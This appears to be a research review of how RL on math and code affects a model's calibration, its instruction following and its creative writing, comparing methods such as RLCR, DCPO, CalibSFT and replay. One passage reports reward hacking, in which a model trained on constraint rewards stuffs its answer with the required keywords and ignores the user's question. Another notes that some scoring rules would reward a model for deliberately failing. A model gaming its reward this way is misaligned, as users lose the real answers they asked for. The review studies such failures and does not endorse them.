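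Training doesn't always make calibration worse in a new domain. Fan and colleagues' math-trained model became 4 points more accurate on code while its ECE fell by 10 points, so its stated confidence must have dropped a little. When they trained on code and tested on math, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.34, nearly all of it because accuracy rose. They averaged over three training runs. Code is close to math, though, so these results are weak evidence about calibration on trivia or medicine.

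All these figures depend on asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which ordinary RLVR never trains it to do. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. During GRPO training on math, this confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on AIME 2024.

They report that overconfidence by this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across their math tests, while overconfidence in stated numbers fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The measure is supposed to be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident answers, so it should never exceed ECE, but it often does in their results. For example, the ECE corresponding to the 0.362 figure is 0.248. They probably calculated the measure differently from the published formula, which makes the size of the increase hard to interpret.

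### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose changing the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared gap between q and that outcome:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

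p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

In the last form, the term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p of being right, so the reward is highest when the model states that chance honestly. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

At p = 0.2, honestly reporting 0.2 confidence earns an expected reward of 0.04. Claiming certainty earns 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.6, the same as a guess under a penalty of 1 for errors. Claiming zero confidence earns 0.

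Some other ways of scoring confidence would reward a model for failing on purpose. Suppose the reward added the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln(0.5) on average, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, which is higher. RLCR avoids this because its penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, can never exceed 1.

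RLCR does not directly teach a model to decline. An attempt with honestly stated confidence never earns less than zero on average, so "I don't know" has no advantage over a low-confidence guess. The user or a program has to decide what confidence is too low to accept.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 15,000 math problems with each reward:

| | Accuracy in math | ECE in math | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
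|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy in math. Outside math, it halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of 0.25 is large and AUROC was only 0.60.

The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which could have improved calibration by itself. The team separated the effect of the analysis from that of the reward in the models trained on HotpotQA. Asking the ordinary RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on other tasks from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model reached 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

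### One reward or two

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's puts accuracy and calibration in conflict. They consider an overconfident model whose more confident responses are also right more often. One way to lower its average confidence is to make those responses less likely, but that also lowers its accuracy.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half of its answers and gets 55% of them right, and states 50% confidence in the other half and gets 45% right. Its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 20 points. If it withheld the 90% answers, the gap would shrink to 5 points, but accuracy on the remaining answers would be only 45%. It would do better to keep all its answers and lower its stated confidence to 55% and 45%.

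Their proof expresses the conflict in terms of gradients, the directions in which the parameters should change to improve each objective. Under a suitable measure of distance, the inner product of the two gradients is −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ), where ℓ is the calibration loss, c is the average confidence, R is whether a response is correct, and φ is that response's confidence. Both factors are positive for the model they consider, so the inner product is negative and the two objectives conflict.

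The proof doesn't show that accuracy and calibration are incompatible. Its calibration gradient treats accuracy as a fixed target, although raising accuracy would also close the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gradients for the two goals can also conflict early in training even if the best final model is both accurate and calibrated, as the RLCR reward implies.

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens. The target confidence is a weighted average of the success rate across the group of sampled answers and the result of the individual answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two of eight answers are correct and the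 weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for a correct answer and 0.125 for a wrong one.

DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the target, which doesn't quite reward honesty. In this example, a model that couldn't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones would be penalized 0.19 on average for stating the true 25%, but only 0.125 for stating 12.5%. The paper's optimality theorem assumes a scoring rule without this flaw.

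DCPO still worked well in experiments with Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 40.0% with GRPO, 32.8% with RLCR and 41.6% with DCPO. Across five math tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. The most direct evidence for training the two separately is that when the team removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

RLCR's effect on accuracy varies a lot between studies. Across Ma and colleagues' five math tests, RLCR scored 56.5% and GRPO scored 60.4%. But GRPO scored only 57.4% when the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence, so most of the difference may come from the prompt. In other teams' tests, RLCR's math accuracy ranged from 1.2 points above ordinary RLVR's (Wang and colleagues) to 7.4 points below it (Lee and Lee's Llama model).

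### Repairs outside the training domain

Ma and colleagues trained on math and tested on math, then did the same for code, so their main experiments leave open whether DCPO's calibration transfers. Other teams have since tested it. The table gives ECE outside math for Qwen3-8B models trained on math. The tests differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Training | Wang and colleagues, general tasks | Lee and Lee, general tasks | Fan and colleagues, code |
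|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| RLCR | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| DCPO | 0.32 | not tested | 0.33 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.17 | not tested | not tested |
| RL-ARC | not tested | 0.17 | not tested |

DCPO did no better than RLCR outside math in either comparison, and on code it did no better than ordinary RLVR. Separating the rewards may protect accuracy in math, but there is little sign that it makes calibration transfer better.

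Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT method addresses a different obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reinforce low confidence only if the model sometimes states it, and in the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5. Training with RLCR lowered ECE, but the stated confidence values stayed close together. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

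They therefore add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each problem and replace each stated confidence with the average of the problem's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 are correct, the correct responses get 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1, so the average confidence across all 50 still equals the success rate of 0.2. They then pick equal numbers of responses for each confidence value so that training covers the whole range. They train the model on the reasoning from correct responses only, but on the confidence values from all the selected responses.

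This improved calibration outside math for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, and average accuracy rose slightly. SFT alone lowered ECE on general tasks from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident overall and worse at telling which of its answers were right.

In Lee and Lee's RL-ARC, the model reports two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the two numbers when the answer is correct and with the square of the reasoning confidence when it is wrong. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 51.6% outside math, compared with 47.2% after ordinary RLVR.

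RL-ARC's lower ECE may come partly from stating lower confidence overall. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning, so the reward favors understatement. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, using only the penalty for wrong answers lowered ECE outside math from 0.20 to 0.15, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.53. Stating lower confidence improves an overconfident model's ECE even if it doesn't make the model's mistakes easier to identify.

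In CREDO, Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate the model's confidence from the tokens' relative probability instead of having the model write a number. This value can vary smoothly, so they can train it directly against a target like DCPO's rather than wait for the model to sample a good number. After training on code, CREDO's ECE on math was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR, 0.21 for DCPO and 0.34 for GRPO. They report that CREDO also had the best calibration when trained on math and tested on code. They didn't test it on factual questions or everyday requests.

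CREDO also makes abstention easier to control. Written confidences cluster on a few values, which left the RLCR model with only 15 usable cutoffs in math, while CREDO had 372. When each model kept only the more confident half of its math answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were correct, compared with 92.7% of GRPO's.

If a model is set to abstain below a confidence cutoff, a cutoff chosen on math problems may not suit other questions, even after these repairs. With CalibSFT followed by RLCR, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 in math and 0.18 on general tasks. Developers should therefore choose the cutoff using questions from the intended use.

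## Checking instruction following

A model can solve a problem correctly and still ignore how the user asked for the answer, for example by writing in the wrong language or exceeding a word limit. A reward for correct final answers does nothing to preserve instruction following. Controlled experiments have found anything from no measurable change in instruction following to a substantial loss after reinforcement learning on math. The result may depend on whether the instructions accompany a math problem.

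### Constraints that a program can check

Researchers usually test instruction following with constraints that a program can verify, such as length, language, format or required phrases. The most common test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types. Here is an invented prompt of this kind:

> Find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Answer in less than 50 words, do not use any commas, and finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?"

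Suppose a model gives the answer 210 in 30 words and ends with the right phrase, but uses a comma. It has met two of the three constraints, so its soft accuracy on this prompt is 2/3. Its hard accuracy is 0 because it did not meet all three. If a model met each constraint 60% of the time, independently, its soft accuracy would be 60%, but its hard accuracy on prompts with three constraints would be about 22% (0.6³). Neither measure depends on whether the sum is right.

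Scoring can also be strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes its first or last line or some of its formatting, so an opening line like "Sure, here you go" doesn't make the response fail.

### Instructions attached to math problems

IFEval mostly contains everyday requests, so a math-trained model could score low simply because it is out of its domain. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that avoids this by attaching constraints to math problems. Its 420 prompts range from primary-school word problems to AIME questions. A third have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three.

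They tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.71% of prompts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Math, without constraints | Math, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
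| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 35.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that models that reason more effectively often struggle to follow instructions. But among the 23 finished models they scored, those with higher math accuracy without constraints tended to have higher hard accuracy too, with a correlation of about +0.77, calculated from the published scores. This doesn't show that math training improves instruction following, because the developers of the stronger models probably also trained them more thoroughly on instructions.

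The team also found that four of the models seldom solved a problem and met its constraints in the same response, and took this as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But low scores on both goals would produce the same pattern without any such trade-off. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22%, so it would do both on only about 8% if the two were unrelated.

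The math scores are better evidence of a conflict, since they fell for most models when the prompts included constraints. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest drop, from 59.8% to 36.4%. Some of the decline could be a scoring problem, because an unusual format can make it harder for a program to find a correct answer. In the four models for which the team broke down results by problem source, the relative drop was larger on the easiest problems than on AIME, which is odd if constraints mainly interfere with difficult reasoning.

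### Before and after training on math

To isolate the effect of training, Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models on problems from DeepScaleR. They used GRPO alone, SFT on solutions from a larger reasoning model, or SFT followed by GRPO. A further GRPO run added a format reward of 0.1 for putting the reasoning between special markers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Math accuracy |
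|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 33.13 | 13.59 |
| RL | 10.48 | 27.26 | 28.39 |
| RL with format reward | 14.52 | 32.50 | 24.80 |
| SFT | 7.86 | 21.03 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.62 | 21.07 | 32.82 |

RL alone lowered hard accuracy by 5.5 points, from 67 prompts to 44. The standard error of a difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, each based on 420 responses, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/420 + p₂(1 − p₂)/420),

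which is about 2.3 points here. The drop is more than twice that, so it is probably real. The loss after SFT, 8.1 points, is clearer still.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score also fell after RL, from 9.76 to 7.85. The 1.9-point drop has a standard error of 2.0, so it could easily be noise. These calculations treat the two sets of responses as independent, which probably overstates the standard error a little because both models answered the same prompts. They also leave out variation between training runs.

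The math-specialized models' scores had little room to fall. Twelve of the 16 trained models scored between 7.1% and 8.6%, regardless of method. Even a model that ignores instructions will meet some constraints by accident, such as a generous word limit, and the clustering suggests that such a model would score about 8%. If so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already close to the minimum before training.

The format reward recovered most of the instruction-following ability that Qwen2.5-7B had lost, though the 4-point gain over ordinary RL is less than two standard errors. It also lowered math accuracy by 3.6 points. The reward doesn't check whether the model followed the user's instructions. It may have helped mainly by separating the reasoning from the answer, so that a comma in the reasoning no longer counted against a "no commas" rule. Fu and colleagues found that models without markers separating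 the two generally did worse on MathIF. The format reward had a negligible effect on the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

### Why IFEval barely moved in another experiment

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that the IFEval score rose from 69.2 to 70.0 after reinforcement learning on math, while Fu and colleagues found a clear drop on MathIF with Qwen2.5-7B. The difference in scoring doesn't explain the conflicting results. The first experiment's IFEval score gave credit for each constraint separately, but MathIF's soft accuracy, which works in much the same way, also fell.

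A more likely explanation is that training on math mostly changes how a model responds to math, as the RL model's small KL divergence on IFEval prompts suggested. If a model's response to "write an email to my boss" has hardly changed, it will follow instructions about the email as well as it did before. MathIF adds its instructions to math problems, where the model's behavior has changed most.

The two experiments also used different models, so this explanation remains untested. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would help test it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports a similar result for everyday prompts. After RL for reasoning and tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 62.4 to 59.8, which is within the noise for a test of this size. Its score on ComplexBench, which uses more complicated instructions, fell by 1.4 points. But DAPO-Qwen-32B's 24-point loss shows that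 IFEval scores do not always stay stable.

### Long reasoning and distant instructions

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought hurts instruction following because it puts more text between the user's instruction and the final answer. In three models, they found that responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. But harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length is the cause.

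They therefore changed the length directly. They continued RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on the length of training responses, giving no reward to responses that ran over:

| Limit during training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
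| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The trend across the limits supports their explanation, but the evidence is weak. None of the four hard-accuracy scores differs clearly from the original 17.14, and even the gap between the shortest and longest limits is less than two standard errors. The 4,000-token limit gave the best math score with almost no change in hard accuracy, so better math did not require worse instruction following in this case.

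Two further experiments left the parameters alone. In the first, the team forced the same model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Its soft accuracy on easy problems fell steadily as they did this more times. In the second, they repeated the user's constraints at the end of the chain of thought, just before the answer:

| Model | Instruction following | Math accuracy |
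|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 → 59.29 (hard) | 70.00 → 63.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 → 21.66 (hard) | 31.67 → 22.38 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 32.26 → 33.14 (soft) | 51.90 → 30.00 |

The reminder improved Qwen3-32B's instruction following by 15 points, far more than the sampling error. This shows that the model could still follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring. However, its math accuracy fell by 6 points. The same reminder lowered Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's math accuracy by 22 points and barely improved its instruction following.

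Repeating an instruction also gives it more emphasis, so the gain may not come entirely from the shorter distance. Repeating it at the start of the prompt instead would help separate the two effects.

### Thinking when no training has changed

A model can also follow instructions less well when it reasons first, a loss that comes from thinking at test time rather than from training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on IFEval and ComplexBench, mostly by comparing each model's answers with and without a chain of thought. They scored only the final answer. With reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all of them did worse on ComplexBench.

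The loss varied a lot between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, compared with 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but those two models also had different training.

Li and colleagues read the responses to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with some structural and lexical constraints, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and failed to follow a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one, such as an English translation in a response meant to contain no English.

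They also measured the model's attention to the constraints while it wrote its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The weights on the constraints were usually lower after reasoning, and the drop was larger when reasoning had hurt performance.

Part of the drop occurs because the weights in each attention calculation add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each token. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005. After 800 more tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.001, even if the model had not shifted its focus. The larger drop in failed cases is therefore more informative than the average drop.

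Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and how well a model followed instructions. Both findings may hold, because a few paragraphs of planning for an email are very different from thousands of tokens on a competition problem. Still, the difference in results makes it hard to treat length as the whole explanation.

The team tried four remedies:

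- adding a few worked examples to the prompt;
- asking the model to review its response and revise it if necessary (self-reflection);
- letting the model decide whether to reason;
- training a separate classifier to make that decision.

These are some of the IFEval scores:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Self-reflection | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
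| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

The classifier was the most reliable remedy, but each model needed its own. Self-reflection required a second response. It worked well for stronger models on IFEval but lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.

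Li and colleagues use reasoning on every prompt as the baseline for their remedies. The remedies look much less impressive when compared with no reasoning at all. For 10 of the 13 models with published scores, turning reasoning off gave a higher IFEval score than the classifier did, although the team evaluated the classifier on only half of the prompts. For simple requests about format, an evaluator should try turning reasoning off first.

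### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control the chain of thought, for example to read it in their own language or process it with a program. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one instruction about the reasoning. The instruction might set a language or a word limit, forbid commas, or require JSON, capital letters or a disclaimer at the end.

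On average, the models followed these instructions 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% of the time in their main response. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, reached 25.0% in its reasoning and 78.7% in its response. In their reasoning, none of the models ever followed the instructions on JSON or capital letters. They did better on the language instruction, which DeepSeek-R1 followed every time.

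The models also followed fewer instructions in their reasoning on harder question sets, even after the team adjusted for length. Telling a model that it had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised the score by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Some of that gain came because the second attempt was shorter, which made word limits easier to meet.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that RLVR may be responsible, because developers pay little attention to the form of the reasoning when they train for correct answers. But Kwon and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RLVR, so the models may never have had this ability. SFT on reasoning rewritten to obey the instructions raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Further training of this kind raised the score to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

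### Training on verifiable instructions

Since a program can check these constraints, developers can also reward models for meeting them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, did this with GRPO, using prompts that combined up to six constraints. They also built IFBench, a test with 58 new types of constraint, because they believed most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. Leading models at the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Those scores predate the 2026 models, so they don't indicate how well current systems do.

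The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already been through SFT and preference training:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints improved performance even on constraint types the model had not practiced, although scores on those types remained much lower. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.2, but performance on open-ended requests fell substantially.

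In one example, the prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model repeated the highlighted keywords and never addressed the question. This is reward hacking, since the program checked only the constraints.

To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that judged the whole response. A response that met the constraints earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

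A model that reasoned before answering still followed instructions well when its reward depended on following them. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to reason before answering, and it scored 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 for the instruct model after similar training. But the trained base model scored only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so it was far from a usable assistant.

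As with other benchmarks, IFEval scores from different studies are not comparable. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7 in Pyatkin and colleagues' tests, 62.4 in *The Reasoning Trap*, 63.6 in Li and colleagues' tests and 80.0 in Huan and colleagues' audit.

Many real instructions, such as a request for a formal tone, are hard to check with a program. *VerIF* (2025) combines program checks with a language model that judges the rest. A model trained with both kinds of check scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 with only the language model and 74.7 with only the program checks. On CFBench, another instruction-following test, removing the language model lowered the score by 13 points, while removing the program checks made almost no difference.

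## Checking creative writing

No program can check whether a story is good, and people who judge stories often disagree. As a result, researchers know less about how math and code training affects a model's fiction writing than about how it affects factual recall or instruction following.

### Measuring quality and variety

Quality and variety need separate tests. Suppose a model answers every request for a ghost story with the same excellent story. A reader who sees it once will rate the model highly, but a user who asks for ten will be disappointed. To measure variety, an evaluator has to sample several stories for each prompt and compare them.

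To measure quality, researchers often show people two stories without saying which model wrote which, and ask which is better. This is slow, so many benchmarks use a judge model instead. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes one such benchmark, Creative Writing v3, which has 32 prompts. Claude Sonnet scores each response against a rubric (a list of criteria) and also compares responses in pairs.

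Judge models may not agree with people about creative writing. *LitBench* (2025) noted that no one had systematically tested how closely their judgments match. The storytelling reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) matched human judgments of creativity 68% of the time. Guessing between two stories would match human judgments 50% of the time.

### Complaints about OpenAI's models

The best-known case is GPT-5.2. At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found its writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

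Altman described a choice about where to spend effort. If OpenAI did less work on writing for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4.5, the prose could get worse even if math and code training didn't harm it. To show harm, OpenAI would have to compare one model's writing before and after that training, and Altman didn't offer that comparison. The complaints were also about prose in general, not fiction.

He promised that later GPT-5 versions would write better than GPT-4.5. If one did so after just as much math and code training, that would show that a model can have that much training and still write well. It wouldn't show whether the training had harmed the model's writing and OpenAI had then repaired the damage.

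OpenAI had seen a similar pattern with its first reasoning model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), human trainers compared anonymized responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in math, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news article about the release, identifies one of these tasks as "personal writing", where the trainers preferred GPT-4o. The trainers were comparing two finished models, so this evidence has the same weakness as the GPT-5.2 case. It is also two years old, which limits its relevance to current models.

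### The closest thing to a controlled test

No published study appears to have scored one model's fiction before and after reinforcement learning on math or code alone. The nearest substitute is *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Each pair of models wrote short stories from the same 20 premises, and GPT-5 did so at two levels of reasoning effort. Seven English and psychology undergraduates read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and chose the story they preferred in each. A judge model also scored the stories.

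| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Judge model's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against V3 | 42.9% | 27% to 58% | 95% |
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43% to 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46% to 81% | 100% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the readers showed no clear preference for or against the reasoning models. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points in a single comparison. Even that figure does not account for variation between readers, so R1's 7-point shortfall could be real or due to chance.

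The readers also compared the stories on five narrower qualities. R1 received 61.4% of the votes for provoking emotion but only 39.3% for being engaging. The interval for emotion excludes 50%, but the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If two models were equally good, at least one interval in six independent comparisons would exclude 50% about 26% of the time.

Comparing R1 with V3 is better than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, because R1 and V3 share a base model. But R1's training covered more than reasoning, so differences between the two models' writing could have other causes. A cleaner experiment would train one instruct model on math alone and have readers compare stories it wrote before and after that training.

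Such an experiment would need many readers, because any two of the seven agreed on their overall preference in only 51.9% of cases, barely more than chance. The study attributes the disagreement to taste rather than carelessness, and some of the evidence supports this. One reader chose the reasoning model in 80% of the pairs and another in 36.7%, a spread too wide to come from random choices. The study also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but this is less convincing because random choices would produce about one unanimous pair in 60.

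By contrast, the judge model preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, including 19 of the 20 pairs where the readers leaned towards V3 overall. In an earlier check on 97 older stories, its scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.64). It tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. Sentence length can't explain its preference for R1, though, because R1's and V3's sentences were about equally long.

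The 95% figure for R1 also exaggerates how strongly the judge preferred its stories. The judge scored each story separately on a five-point scale, and the higher score won, however small the difference. R1's average lead was only 0.21 points. An evaluator who relied on this judge would still have reported that reasoning training improved DeepSeek's fiction, a claim the human votes do not support.

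### How rewarding correct answers reduces variety

The reasons to expect a loss of variety are clearer. A right-or-wrong reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't encourage a model to keep producing several different ones. The model also trains on its own samples, so common correct answers get more reinforcement than rare ones.

Take the earlier example of a model that gives correct answer A 40% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.5. In a simplified model of training, each answer has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. The average change in an answer's score is proportional to

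probability × (reward − average reward).

This is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B. A's score rises four times as fast, so A becomes even more common relative to B, which widens the gap at the next step. Continuing the calculation until the model is right 98% of the time gives the last row of this table:

| | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% |
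| If A and B grew in proportion | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Following the average update | 94% | 4% | 2% |

In Shenfeld and colleagues' idealized account of reinforcement learning, A and B would stay at four to one, as in the middle row. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that the less favorable process is hard to reverse because, as a correct answer becomes rare, it seldom appears among the samples, so training hardly ever reinforces it.

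To measure the loss, they calculate the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. This chance is 1 − Σq², where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. In the example, it falls from 0.32 to about 0.09. Accuracy directly affects pass@k and the count of different correct answers, but not this measure.

### Narrowing in math, code and stories

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this on five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, including graph coloring, algebra and Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods, making 15 comparisons in all. The measure fell in 14 of them. In Python, the model originally solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

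Commercial models were also highly repetitive on these problems. On a harder set of graph-coloring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because the team had no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

The team's remedy, called replay, can reduce the loss of variety without lowering accuracy. It saves one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. Across three model sizes, adding replay generally improved both success rates and variety.

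In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on math and sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems. During training, the responses became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

They then counted three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning that recurred in at least half of the responses to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on problems the model had not trained on. The narrowing therefore also occurred on new problems, though less strongly.

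Neither team tested stories. Zhang and colleagues found the strongest narrowing in algebraic and symbolic steps, which stories rarely contain, so fiction might be less affected. Sampling stories from checkpoints of a math run would help settle this.

Reinforcement learning on stories themselves can reduce variety. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human stories from Reddit, then rewarded it when a judge model preferred its story to a human one. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human ones. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, so the percentages depend on its judgments.

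A KL penalty did little to solve the problem. Even the strongest penalty the team tried produced less human-like stories than their own method, and it limited the gain in quality. They suggest this is because the penalty applies to each token separately, while tone and structure are properties of the whole story. For example, a story can be ominous throughout without containing many unlikely words.

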